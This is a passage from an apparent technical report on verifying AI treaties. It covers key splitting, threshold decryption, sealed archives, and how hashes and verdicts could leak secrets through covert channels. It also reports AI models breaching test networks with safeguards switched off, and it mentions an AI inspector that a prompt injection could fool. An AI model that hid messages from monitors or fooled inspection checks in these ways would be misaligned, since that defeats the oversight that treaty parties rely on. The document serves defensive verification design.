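Desmedt, in *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature*, later proposed a method that provably leaves no room for hidden messages, with treaty verification as one application.

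Encryption also uses random numbers, and whichever processor encrypts the host's records could hide data in them. The inspectorate's processor could hide pieces of the model's weights, and the host's could hide the results of forbidden computations. One remedy is to derive the random numbers from a seed to which both parties contribute, as the gateway does for packet headers. Each party's processor inside the facility can then repeat the encryption and compare every bit. The seed must stay in the facility, or the inspectorate could use it to decrypt the records.

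### Dividing a key into shares

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key so that someone holding a single share learns nothing about the key. Cutting the key in half is less secure, because each holder knows half the digits and can guess the rest far more easily than the whole key.

Suppose the secret is 5 and all arithmetic is modulo 17. Someone picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line 5 + 3x. The shares are the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. The secret is its value at x = 0.

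Any two holders can recover the secret. For example, the first and third shares are two steps apart and differ by 6, so the line rises by 3 at each step. The first share is 8, and the secret is one step back, at 5.

A holder with only the 8 cannot narrow down the secret. A secret of 0 with a slope of 8 would give that share, and so would a secret of 16 with a slope of 9, because 16 + 9 = 25, which is 8 modulo 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, so all remain equally likely. To require three shares, the parties use a parabola instead of a line, because two points do not determine a parabola.

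Real schemes replace 17 with a number about 77 digits long. Simmons, in *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, explains that each share must be at least as large as the secret if a group too small to recover the secret is to learn nothing about it. The parties should therefore split the key rather than the archive. Splitting the 1,260 petabytes in Cankaya's storage estimate into three such shares would take up 3,780 petabytes, while three shares of a 256-bit key take up 96 bytes.

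An archive may last for decades, so a thief could steal one share now and another years later. The holders can guard against this by refreshing their shares without changing the secret. They share out the number 0 with a new line, for example 0 + 2x, and add its values of 2, 4 and 6 to their old shares. The new shares are 10, 15 and 3 (20 modulo 17), which still give 5. But the old first share and the new third share together give 2 instead of 5. Refreshing works only if the holders erase their old shares.

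### Decrypting without assembling the key

If the holders pooled their shares to rebuild the key, the computer that did so could open the whole archive. Threshold decryption avoids this. The host chooses a secret number x1, and the inspectorate chooses another, x2. The decryption key is x = x1 + x2, but nobody ever calculates it.

Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, in *REACTIVE*, describe how electronic elections use this method to keep votes secret, with officials called trustees as the holders. In the toy example below, x1 is 4, x2 is 7, and someone encrypts the number 5.

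| Step | Calculation | Result modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|
| The host publishes 3^x1 | 3^4 = 81 | 13 |
| The inspectorate publishes 3^x2 | 3^7 = 2,187 | 11 |
| Anyone multiplies the two to get the public key | 13 × 11 = 143 | 7 |
| The sender picks a random number, 2, and sends 3^2 | 3^2 = 9 | 9 |
| The sender also sends the 5, multiplied by the public key squared | 5 × 7^2 = 245 | 7 |
| The host raises the 9 to the power x1 | 9^4 = 6,561 | 16 |
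| The inspectorate raises the 9 to the power x2 | 9^7 = 4,782,969 | 2 |
| The two partial results are multiplied | 16 × 2 = 32 | 15 |

The sender disguised the 5 by multiplying it by 7^2, which is 15 modulo 17. The two partial results also multiply to 15, so the holders can undo the disguise by finding the only number that gives 7 when multiplied by 15 modulo 17, which is 5. Neither holder revealed its share. Anyone could find shares this small by trial and error, but nobody knows a practical way to find full-sized ones on an ordinary computer.

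Because a holder could sabotage the result by submitting a wrong partial result, each holder attaches a short zero-knowledge proof that it used the share behind its published number. To let any two of three parties decrypt, the parties hold Shamir shares of x, which are points on a line, and adjust each partial result for the holder's position on that line.

The riskiest step is creating the key. In the example, the inspectorate could wait until the host has published 13 and then publish 2. The public key would be 13 × 2 = 26, which is 9 modulo 17, or 3^2. The inspectorate would then know that the full key is 2 and could open everything alone. To prevent this, each party must prove that it knows the secret behind its published number, or hand over a hash of that number before seeing anyone else's.

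The mistake is easy to make. Benaloh and colleagues found it in a published election protocol. When all three trustees had to take part, two dishonest ones could choose a key they controlled, and the shares they sent to the honest trustee would still pass every check.

### An archive from key creation to opening

For AI treaties, the sealed archive is the least developed of the four types of design. No detailed proposal for one seems to exist, so the procedure below combines known techniques, and nobody has built it. It assumes that the host, the inspectorate and a neutral state each hold a share of the key, and that any two of them can decrypt the records together.

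Before monitoring starts, the three parties create a joint public key, each using its own computers and software. They publish their contributions and the proofs, and each party confirms that the archive uses the resulting key.

Every hour, a machine in the host's facility generates a new record key and encrypts that hour's records with a fast conventional cipher. It then encrypts the record key with the joint public key and stores the encrypted key beside the records. A year's 8,760 encrypted keys would need about a megabyte or less. Because each hour has its own key, the holders can open one hour's records without exposing the rest. All three parties also receive a hash of the encrypted file, so nobody can replace it later without being detected.

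The inspectorate also needs proof that the file contains the right records, because encrypted noise looks the same as encrypted traffic. The Clipper chip, which the US government proposed for encrypted telephones in 1993, had a similar weakness. Two agencies, the Treasury Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would each hold half of every chip's key and release it to investigators with legal authority. Each call carried a data field identifying the key investigators needed. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could forge this field, because its checksum had only 16 bits and about 65,000 attempts would usually produce a fake that passed. The call stayed encrypted, but the government could no longer decrypt it with the two halves it held. Both agencies also belonged to the executive branch, so splitting the key between them offered little protection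 against the government itself.

In an AI archive, the evaluation cluster could make random checks. The inspectorate names one of the gateway's hashes, and the host gives the cluster the record key for that hour and the random number it used to lock the key. The cluster decrypts the packets behind the hash and hashes them again, then locks the record key again with the same random number. If a hash covers 150 packets, the cluster decrypts only about 30 kilobytes. If the new hash and locked key match the ones the parties already hold, the holders could later recover those packets without the host's help. As with ordinary challenges, a few hundred random checks would probably expose a host that had spoiled 1 percent of the archive.

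A zero-knowledge proof could replace the check of the locked key with fairly little computation. Proving the same for all the records would be much harder, since an hour of traffic is 144 terabytes in the storage estimate.

To open an hour of records, the inspectorate names the records it wants and obtains whatever authorization the treaty requires. At least two holders independently check the authorization and calculate partial results for that hour's locked key. They encrypt these results so that only the evaluation cluster can read them, because anyone with two of them and a copy of the archive could read the whole hour. The cluster recovers the record key, decrypts the records, checks them against the gateway's hashes, and produces a verdict as it would for a challenge. The parties then wipe the cluster.

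If the archive holds only traffic, the host can still obstruct a replay by deleting the model, but adding every version of the model to the archive would let a successful thief take far more.

The parties might also want the archive to stay locked even if two key holders conspire before a case is accepted. Simmons's paper on prepositioned schemes describes a missile battery with twelve officers, each holding a piece of the launch code. All twelve pieces together are useless until a commander sends one more, and then any two officers can launch. A treaty council could similarly hold the missing piece of an archive key and release it only after accepting a case. That would protect the host better, but it would also give the council a veto over opening the archive.

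### Veto and collusion

The number of shares needed to decrypt the archive determines who can block decryption and who can decrypt it improperly. The percentages in the table are illustrative, not estimates. They assume that a thief has a 5 percent chance of getting any one share, each holder has a 5 percent chance of losing its share, and all these events are independent.

| Rule | Who can open the archive | Who can block it alone | Theft of enough shares | Loss of access |
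|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of two | host and inspectorate together | either one | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Two of three | any two of host, inspectorate and neutral state | nobody | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| Three of three | all three together | any one | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

Under the two-of-two rule, neither the inspectorate nor someone who breaks into its computers can read the archive without the host's share. But the host can withhold that share, which gives the accused party a veto over the evidence. This makes the archive only slightly better than records the host keeps itself. The improvement is that a host with something to hide would have to claim it had lost a key instead of its data, which is less believable because a 32-byte key is much easier to back up than 45,000 disks.

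Under the two-of-three rule, no single party can veto opening the archive. If the host refuses, the inspectorate and the neutral state can open it together. They could also do so secretly, so the host has to rely on the neutral state's honesty to protect its secrets. The inspectorate's worry is that the neutral state will side with the host to block an opening. The host and the neutral state could also open the archive without the inspectorate, but the host would gain little by reading its own records.

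The three-of-three rule best protects the secrets, but any party can block an opening or ruin the archive by accident. Such an accident happened in November 2025 to the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for people who design these systems. Its members had spent a month voting online to fill seven positions, according to heise online's *WTF*. The voting system, Helios, needed keys from all three trustees to count the votes, so that no two could collude. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his key, and nobody could recover the result. The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in an announcement that Gutmann (2025) reposted to a cryptography mailing list in *When your security is too secure*.

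*IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reported that the association reran the election and changed the rule to require only two of the three trustees' keys. The association also introduced a written procedure for handling keys, and Yung resigned as a trustee. Readers of Schneier's blog pointed out that two trustees could now collude, which the old rule had prevented. The members could vote again, but nobody could recreate a year of a data center's traffic if the key to those records were lost.

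Benaloh and colleagues describe a simple way to get a two-of-three rule. Three trustees sit around a table, and each gives a copy of its key to the trustee on its left. Any two trustees then have all three keys between them. The program that creates the keys can be about a dozen lines long, so a trustee with some expertise can read it during the ceremony. A full threshold scheme is more flexible, but its program is long enough that even an expert might not want to review it on the spot.

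The percentages in the table also depend on the holders being independent, and Benaloh and colleagues doubt that trustees in real elections are. They report that trustees typically use identical software, often from a single supplier, and press the buttons they are told to press. If a flaw in shared software had a 1 percent chance of exposing every share, the chance of theft would rise from 0.725 to about 1.7 percent under the two-of-three rule, and from 0.0125 to about 1.0 percent under the three-of-three rule, removing most of the benefit of the third key. A neutral state that borrowed its software from the inspectorate would in effect give the inspectorate its share.

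The parties can rely less on any one neutral state by splitting the third share again. Simmons suggests something similar for national control teams, whose members could each hold part of their country's input. Suppose five neutral states each hold one piece of the third share, and any three pieces are enough to use it. Under the same 5 percent assumptions, the chance of theft and the chance of losing access both fall to about 0.26 percent. To read the archive without the host, the inspectorate would have to persuade three governments instead of one. This seems the best of these rules for an AI treaty, though five governments would have to build or buy equipment they understand.

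### Whether the encrypted copy should leave the site

Cankaya's working paper recommends that confidential data never leave the monitored facility, "not even in encrypted form". The main objection is that the host could destroy everything in its own building, including the encrypted copy. The IAEA has faced a version of this problem since 2021, when Iran began keeping the recordings from the agency's cameras itself.

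Storing the records separately from the locked keys does not solve the problem. If the host alone stores either one, it can make the archive unreadable by deleting it.

They could, however, make destruction hard to hide. Cankaya assumes that a cheating state wants to stay undetected, so a rule deters it if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss it would suffer if caught, exceeds what it expects to gain. The guards and cameras protecting the evaluation cluster could also protect the archive if it were kept in a storage room next door, locked and watched by both parties. If the archive stored only the tokens, a year of answers would fit on some 900 disks. The host could still burn down the room, but that would be harder to pass off as a routine disk failure than the loss of one file.

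An off-site copy would survive even an open break with the treaty. But a thief could keep a stolen copy until someone found a way to decrypt it. A large quantum computer could calculate the shares in the threshold scheme above from the numbers that the parties publish. Cryptographers have designed replacements that should resist quantum computers, and they expect conventional ciphers with 256-bit keys to resist them too.

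Such expectations can suddenly prove wrong, as when the mathematician J. M. Pollard broke one of the two signature methods in Simmons's paper on hidden messages the week after Simmons presented it. An archive's contents may have to stay secret for decades, which strengthens Cankaya's case for keeping even encrypted records on site.

Shamir's method does not depend on any mathematical problem being hard to solve, so faster computers do not weaken it. The host could split each hour's record key into Shamir shares and send one to each holder by courier, instead of locking the key with a public key. Each holder would receive about 280 kilobytes of shares a year. The holders would need a way to check that the shares were correct, and the secrecy of the records would still depend on the conventional cipher. The parties could guard against a broken cipher by encrypting the records twice, with unrelated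 methods and separate keys. Simmons's chain of signatures had a similar advantage, because each party could use a different algorithm.

When the treaty no longer requires the records, the holders can destroy their key shares. This makes every copy of the records, including stolen ones, unreadable unless someone breaks the cipher. Under a three-of-three rule, the host can ensure this by destroying its own share. Under a two-of-three rule, it also has to trust another holder to destroy theirs, and no holder can prove that it kept no copy of its share.

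Sending the archive off-site would also weaken the monitoring. The data center in the storage estimate would send out 320 gigabits of encrypted data per second on top of its normal traffic, unless it compressed the records first. Because encrypted data looks random, a dishonest host could replace some of it with the results of forbidden work, so the parties would have to check the whole stream as carefully as they check the gateway's hashes.

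A small sample avoids most of these difficulties. Each day, after the gateway has sent its hashes, the inspectorate could choose 3,000 at random, and the host would immediately encrypt the answers behind them for an off-site archive. At 150 packets per hash, that comes to 90 megabytes a day, or about 33 gigabytes a year. The host could not delete these answers later, and a thief who broke the encryption would get only a tiny fraction of the traffic. The weights would stay on site. Such a sample would preserve evidence of widespread cheating, but it would rarely help in a dispute about a particular answer. The data center would produce about 115 billion hashes a day, so any given hash would have about a one in 38 million chance of being sampled.

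## What an intruder gains under each design

This comparison assumes that, under each design, an intruder controls the inspectorate's headquarters network for a week, can copy or change any file, and leaves unnoticed. The inspectorate monitors the 100,000-chip data center used in the storage estimate. No such inspectorate exists, so the comparison is based on how the designs should work.

| What headquarters holds | What the intruder can read at once | What the intruder may read later | What the intruder can falsify |
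|---|---|---|---|
| Readable records | customers' questions and answers, and the weights if there are memory snapshots | nothing further | any unsigned record |
| Encrypted records, with all keys on the same network | the same, after reaching the keys | the same, if a key leaks after the theft | any unsigned record |
| Encrypted records, with a split key | file sizes and dates | everything, with enough shares or a broken cipher | requests to open the archive |
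| Hashes | times, numbers and labels | contents that are short or easy to guess | unsigned hashes, and perhaps the choice of challenges |
| Verdicts | which checks the host passed or failed | facts that many verdicts reveal together | unsigned verdicts and public announcements |

At 10 gigabits per second, the intruder could copy a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes, and the inspectorate could do nothing afterwards to make the stolen weights useless. A year of answers, stored as 25 petabytes of tokens, would take 231 days to copy. In a week the intruder could take about 3 percent of them, and would presumably choose the most valuable.

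Encryption adds little protection if the keys are on the same network as the records. The inspectorate's analysts have to read the records, so at least one machine on that network must be able to decrypt them, and an intruder who takes over that machine can read them without finding the key. Keeping the keys in a trusted execution environment would make them harder to copy, but *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, says that such hardware typically gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

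If the key is split, the intruder leaves with encrypted records and one share of the key. That share becomes useless if the holders discover the breach and refresh their shares. During the week, however, the intruder could pose as the inspectorate and ask the neutral state to help decrypt an hour of records. The neutral state should confirm every request through a channel outside the headquarters network. If the holders also encrypt their partial results so that only the evaluation cluster can read them, an intruder who deceives the neutral state would obtain only a verdict.

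An intruder who replaced stored hashes could make an honest host fail its challenges, or help a cheating host swap a bad record for a clean one. Signatures from the gateway would expose the change, provided the signing keys never leave the facility. An intruder could also steal the starting value of the random number generator that picks the challenges, which would be harder to detect. A host that knew which hashes the inspectorate would pick could cheat everywhere else without being caught, even at 3,000 checks a day. The inspectorate can prevent this by drawing fresh random numbers only after the hashes arrive.

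If the inspectorate holds only verdicts, an intruder could change "not compliant" to "compliant" or announce an invented violation in the inspectorate's name. Outsiders can detect either deception if the computers in the evaluation cluster sign each verdict.

### Guessing what a hash covers

An attacker can test guesses about a record against its hash, and Cankaya and colleagues calculated how long an answer must be to resist this. In their storage estimate, each hash covers a single token in a standard message. A model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so if the rest of the message were predictable, the attacker could hash all 200,000 versions and look up each stolen hash in the resulting table. This would reveal every answer.

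Each additional token multiplies the number of possible messages by 200,000. For the attacker's speed, the authors took the rate of a Bitcoin-mining chip, 200 trillion hashes a second or 5.2 × 10^20 a month. A chip built for these longer messages would probably be 10 to 100 times slower. The longest message that the faster chip could search completely in a month is:

n = log(5.2 × 10^20) / log(200,000) ≈ 3.9 tokens

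A thousand chips would raise the limit only to about 4.5 tokens. Meaningful text is easier to guess, because only some tokens plausibly follow the ones before. If the attacker needs to try only 1,000 candidates per token, one chip's limit rises to about 6.9 tokens. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest putting at least 10 tokens in each message. With 1,000 candidates per token, one chip would need about 160 million years to try every combination.

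Ten tokens may still be too few, because chatbots often begin with stock phrases and an attacker could use a language model to rank likely continuations. If that narrowed each token to 10 candidates on average, the same chip could try all 10 billion combinations in less than a millisecond.

Hashing longer stretches of traffic protects better. According to the paper, a hash covering 100 packets would remove the problem even with one token per packet. At 150 packets per hash, as in the example of the two customers, even two candidates per token would leave about 10^45 combinations. The attacker would also have to guess the answers to several customers and the order in which their packets were mixed.

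Length does not help if the intruder already has the data. If one hash covers a download of a public software package, an intruder can hash the same package and learn that the host uses it. An intruder could also recognize openly published models in the treaty's register. Someone who had stolen a document elsewhere could use a matching hash to prove to a buyer that it was genuine.

The other remedy is to include something unpredictable in each message. Messages in the usual format already contain an identifier and a creation time. The time is in whole seconds, so it adds almost no unpredictability if the inspectorate has logged when each hash arrived. A random 128-bit identifier would prevent guessing, as long as headquarters had no copy of it. But a host that chose its own identifiers could hide information in them, and Cankaya and colleagues want treaty rules to limit such uncheckable data.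 The parties' processors could instead generate the identifiers together inside the facility, as they do for packet headers.

Even unguessable hashes reveal when traffic passed and how much. At full load, the example data center would produce about 1.3 million hashes a second. If the rate halved at the same hours every day, an intruder could infer roughly where the customers live. A sudden lasting rise might indicate a new product, and a drop to zero might indicate an outage. The host's labels would reveal more, because they distinguish answers from file downloads. These are inferences from the design, and nobody has measured how much an intruder could learn this way.

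The gateway could hide the traffic volume by sending a fixed number of hashes per second and hashing filler when traffic is light. The host would have to store or regenerate the filler to answer challenges. The inspectorate would also lose a clue to how busy the chips were.

### How much a verdict can carry

Each verdict in Agentic Witnessing is one of four answers ("True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error"), so it carries at most 2 bits. A day's 3,000 verdicts carry at most 6,000 bits, or 750 bytes. Leaking a one-terabyte model at that rate would take more than 3.6 million years.

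The ceiling assumes that someone manipulates every verdict to carry a message. Honest verdicts carry much less information because most are the same. If 99.9 percent are "True" and the rest are split evenly among the other three options, 3,000 verdicts carry about 39 bits on average.

The ceiling holds only if nothing except the answer can vary. If a reply could arrive at any of 1,000 distinguishable moments, its timing would add about 10 bits. A message that could include any of the day's 115 billion hashes would carry about 37 bits for each hash included. The cluster should therefore reply at fixed times and refer only to the hashes in the inspectorate's challenge.

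Even a small leak can be valuable. An encryption key is only 256 bits long, so 750 bytes could hold 23 of them. An intruder who can choose the inspectorate's questions can also combine many verdicts to work out a single fact. Suppose a secret model has up to a trillion parameters. The intruder could ask whether it has more than 500 billion, then halve the remaining range with each further question. Twenty yes-or-no answers would narrow the number to a range of about a million. A single answer might reveal whether a particular defense ministry uses the model.

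A treaty can limit what an intruder learns by fixing the questions in advance. Under the example rule, the cluster always checks whether a registered model produced the record, and repeating the check on the same record reveals nothing new. The host should have to approve any new test, especially one with a threshold that the inspectorate can change. An AI inspector that accepts freely worded questions is more useful for judging whether a use is forbidden, but it gives an intruder much more freedom to search for secrets.

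A failed check also carries information, because it is in effect a fifth answer. Cankaya and colleagues estimated a similar leak in which a host signals to the outside by cutting off answers to customers. An answer of up to 8,000 tokens can stop in about 8,000 places, so the stopping point carries about 13 bits. At the failure rates Meta reported from training Llama 3, a data center with 200,000 chips would have about 96 genuine hardware failures a day. A host could fake that many failures and send roughly 1,000 bits a day.

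In an evaluation cluster, the inspectorate's computers could signal by failing on purpose. If they could fail on any of 3,000 checks without consequences, the pattern of failures would carry up to 3,000 bits. If the treaty allowed only ten failures a day, the choice of which ten would carry about 94 bits. Retries need a limit too, since each one is another opportunity to fail. The cluster should report a failure at the time the verdict was due, so nobody outside can see at which step the replay stopped.

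Cankaya proposes that, after a mismatch, the parties disclose more data in agreed steps until they can attribute it to error or malice. A dishonest inspectorate could cause faults deliberately to obtain that data, so the early steps of any investigation should stay inside the facility.

### Moving the risk from headquarters to the sites

Keeping records away from headquarters moves some of the risk to the evaluation clusters at the sites. The expected loss in a year is the sum of the risks at all the places that hold data:

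expected loss = p₁ × D₁ + p₂ × D₂ + … + pₙ × Dₙ

Here p is the probability of a breach at one place during the year, and D is the damage the breach would do. Only the risk that a verification system adds should count against it, because thieves can attack the host's own servers with or without a treaty.

If a host runs the same secret model at every site, an intruder who steals the host's readable records from headquarters does the same damage however many sites the host has.

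| Place | Chance of a breach per year | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters with readable records | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |
| Headquarters with only hashes and verdicts | 5% | 20 | 1 |
| Each on-site evaluation cluster | 0.1% | 700 | 0.7 |

Removing the readable records cuts the expected loss at headquarters from 50 to 1, but the cluster at each site adds 0.7. With n sites, the total expected loss is 1 + 0.7n. For 20 sites that is 15, less than a third of the loss with a readable central archive. The losses are equal at 70 sites, where 1 + 0.7 × 70 = 50. With 100 sites, the on-site design has the larger expected loss, at 71.

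The break-even point depends heavily on how secure the clusters are. It falls to 35 sites if each cluster has a 0.2 percent chance of a breach, and to 7 if the chance is 1 percent.

The comparison changes if each site has its own secrets, because a central archive then becomes more valuable with every site added. Suppose 20 sites each have secrets worth 700. A central archive of readable records has an expected loss of 5 percent of 14,000, or 700 a year, compared with 15 for the on-site design. When each site has its own secrets, the on-site design is better for any number of sites, unless a cluster is almost as likely to suffer a breach as headquarters.

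Sharing clusters greatly reduces the expected loss for a host that runs the same model at many small sites. In the example with 100 sites, using one cluster for every ten sites would reduce the expected loss from 71 to 8, not counting the risk of moving records between sites.

The formula does not show how bad the worst year could be, because an attacker who finds a flaw shared by all the clusters could steal secrets from many sites at once. Cankaya warns that attackers could rehearse on replicas of the equipment, then attempt only the attacks that worked reliably. They would still have to defeat every layer of protection at the real site.

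Cankaya's standard is that verification should not make the facility less secure, which in this example means adding almost no risk. The working paper identifies three ways a malicious inspectorate could get secrets out: through the fiber that the host monitors, through hidden signals that cross the facility's boundary, or by corrupting inspectors and guards. It suggests countering corruption with inspection teams whose members come from diverse backgrounds and watch one another. Nobody has tested how well these defenses would work together.

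### How AI is changing the cost of intrusion

The probability of a breach can change quickly, as tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) illustrate. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to an AISI report. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models compromised a much better protected network without human help.

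AISI spent five months building the harder network, Zero Energy, without deliberately leaving a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

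The test conditions favored the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally restrict their use in cyberattacks, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect performance with those safeguards on. No defenders were responding to the attack, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. In separate tests, described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

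Evidence from real attacks is more mixed. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates in September 2026, but that attacks had not risen comparably. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a clear increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The centre said AI was making attacks faster and cheaper, but attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses.

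Low costs let an attacker try repeatedly. At $168 a run, 1,000 runs would cost $168,000. If each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of breaching headquarters, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63 percent. Real attempts would not be independent, since failures could alert the defenders and a method that fails once may keep failing. Even so, treaty negotiators should not assume that the inspectorate's risk will stay constant for decades.

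In the worked example, if the chance of a breach at headquarters doubled to 10 percent, the break-even point would rise from 70 sites to 140, provided the clusters became no easier to attack. That assumption is plausible for attacks over the internet, because the clusters have no ordinary network connection, but less certain for attacks that exploit flaws in their software. Anyone can send the chatbot a question, and if the inspectorate happened to challenge that record, the cluster would process whatever the sender had written. An attacker might use AI to find a flaw that such a question could exploit, though any stolen data would still have to leave through the verdicts or a hidden signal. If the risk doubled at the clusters too, the break-even point would stay at 70 sites, but the expected loss under both designs would double.

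## Settling disputes when the inspectorate lacks the records

Keeping records away from headquarters limits what spies can steal, but it also leaves the inspectorate with little evidence when a host denies a violation. Suppose the evaluation cluster checks a chatbot's answer under the example rule and returns "not compliant", and the host blames a faulty chip. Headquarters has only a hash, a time and a verdict, which are not enough to determine who is right.

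### Four kinds of dispute

A broken chip and an unregistered model can produce the same mismatch. If the host blames a fault, the parties have to examine the inputs, the outputs and the technical details of the run to determine whether there was a violation.

A host might instead accept that its machines worked properly but contest the verdict. The parties would then need to repeat the check, preferably on different equipment. Inspectors may also have to search old records for something nobody looked for at the time, for example if a whistleblower reports in March that the host ran a secret model in January. Even when the inspectorate is sure of a violation, it may have to persuade other states, some of which trust neither the inspectorate nor the host.

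| Design | Fault or violation | Contested verdict | New suspicion about old data | Persuading other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable records at headquarters | inspectors can examine the run | they can repeat the check | they can search everything they collected | they can show signed records |
| Information barrier that erases its data | only a new measurement can help | the same, if the object is still there | no data left | states must trust the equipment |
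| Hashes, with records at the host | possible if the host submits the records | the same | the same, until the host may delete them | a match proves the records are unaltered, but showing them reveals secrets |
| Signed verdicts, with no records | no data left | no data left | no data left | signatures prove what the cluster reported, not that it was right |
| Zero-knowledge proofs, with no records | a failed proof does not show the cause | any state can check the proof again | only the statement already proved | strong, for that statement |
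| Sealed archive | possible if enough key holders agree | the same | the same, for whatever the archive contains | a neutral key holder can confirm the result |

Keeping readable records at headquarters serves all four purposes, but a breach could then do serious damage. Keeping only the verdicts serves almost none of them. Because the parties wipe the evaluation cluster after each check, anyone re-examining a result needs a copy that the host or an archive has kept.

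A state that trusts neither party can check an old zero-knowledge proof without seeing any secrets, which is an unusual advantage. But a proof that a registered model produced an answer can't settle a later suspicion that a customer used the model for fraud.

### How many alarms are real

A failed check is weak evidence of a violation if violations are rare. Suppose that one check in 100,000 involves a violation, and that the cluster detects 99 percent of violations and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of compliant records. Then only about 1 percent of failed checks would involve a violation. These rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

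In 10 million checks there would be 100 violations, of which the cluster would catch 99. The other 9,999,900 checks would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of about 10,100 alarms would be real, or roughly 1 percent. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = v × d / (v × d + (1 − v) × f)

Here v is the share of checks that involve a violation, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. At 3,000 checks a day, the inspectorate would get about three false alarms a day and one real alarm every 34 days. If it treated each alarm as proof, it would make about 1,100 accusations a year, and only 11 would be justified.

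If the records still exist, the parties can repeat the check. Suppose the repeat has the same error rates as the original check and its errors are independent. About 98 of the 99 real alarms would recur, but only 10 of the 10,000 false ones. The share of alarms that are real would rise from 1 to 91 percent.

Some errors are not independent. Cankaya's emulator would have repeated its mismatch with the H100 on every run until someone added the missing Nvidia routine. The table shows how much such systematic errors matter.

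| Share of false alarms that recur on every repeat | Real alarms after one check | After one repeat | After two repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0% | 90.7% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 47.1% | 49.2% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

If even 1 percent of the false alarms have a cause that persists between checks, repeating the check cannot raise the share of alarms that are real above about half. Repetition also cannot correct a systematic miss. For example, an AI inspector that is vulnerable to a certain prompt injection will clear a record containing it every time.

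Repeating the check is therefore useful only if the method changes. The parties could replay the work on the same model of chip that the host uses, instead of an emulator, or use software from another supplier. They can do this only if someone has kept the full record, because the check cannot be redone from a stored verdict alone.

The number of alarms can also reveal large-scale falsification. With an average of three false alarms a day, ten or more would occur by chance on only about one day in 900. If the host falsified 1 percent of its records, there would be about 30 extra alarms a day, far more than chance would plausibly produce. But falsifying one record in 100,000 would add only about one alarm a month to the usual 90, so the inspectorate has to resolve individual alarms to find a violation that rare.

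### Fault or violation at Fordow

Nuclear inspectors faced both possibilities in one month at Fordow, an Iranian plant that enriches uranium by raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. On an unannounced visit on 21 January 2023, they found that Iran had connected two cascades, or groups of centrifuges, in a way substantially different from what it had declared. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), Iran said it had made the change on 16 January, after another unannounced inspection earlier that day. The agency told Iran that failing to declare the change in advance was inconsistent with its obligations. The inspectors had little to interpret because they could compare the pipes with the declaration.

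That month the agency also found particles of uranium enriched to 83.7 percent, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60 percent. The particles could have come from secret production of material close to weapons grade, or from an unintended fluctuation in the enrichment process. In 2021 Iran reported such fluctuations at another plant, and the agency's samples confirmed enrichment of up to 63 percent.

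The IAEA accepted Iran's explanation for the 2023 particles. It reported in September 2023 that it had found no sign that Iran was collecting uranium enriched above 60 percent, and that a check of the plant's whole inventory that spring had given no indication of diversion. A test that showed only whether any particle exceeded 60 percent would have given a correct answer, but the agency could not have interpreted it without the measured values, further inspections and an account of the plant's uranium.

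### The samples from North Korea

Detailed evidence can also expose a violation that a fixed test would miss. In May 1992 North Korea declared to the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the Yongbyon laboratory where the work had taken place and took samples of plutonium and waste.

The agency could estimate from the samples when the plutonium had been separated. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years and decays into americium-241. Separating plutonium from used fuel removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. The ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. The agency's results pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium and the waste also should have matched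 if both came from one operation, but they did not.

If North Korea had allowed only an information barrier that checked whether the declared material was plutonium and whether some of it dated from 1990, the material could have passed both checks. A barrier could have tested for several dates, but only if someone had thought to include that test beforehand. With the samples, analysts could pursue inconsistencies that nobody had predicted.

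The samples showed that the declaration was incomplete, but not how much plutonium was missing. To find out, the agency asked to inspect two sites it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the agency's governing board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the UN Security Council.

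### Iran's sealed recordings

Between 2021 and 2022, the IAEA's cameras in Iran made recordings that the agency could not watch. This arrangement was similar to the AI design in which the host keeps the records, but it lacked the hashes.

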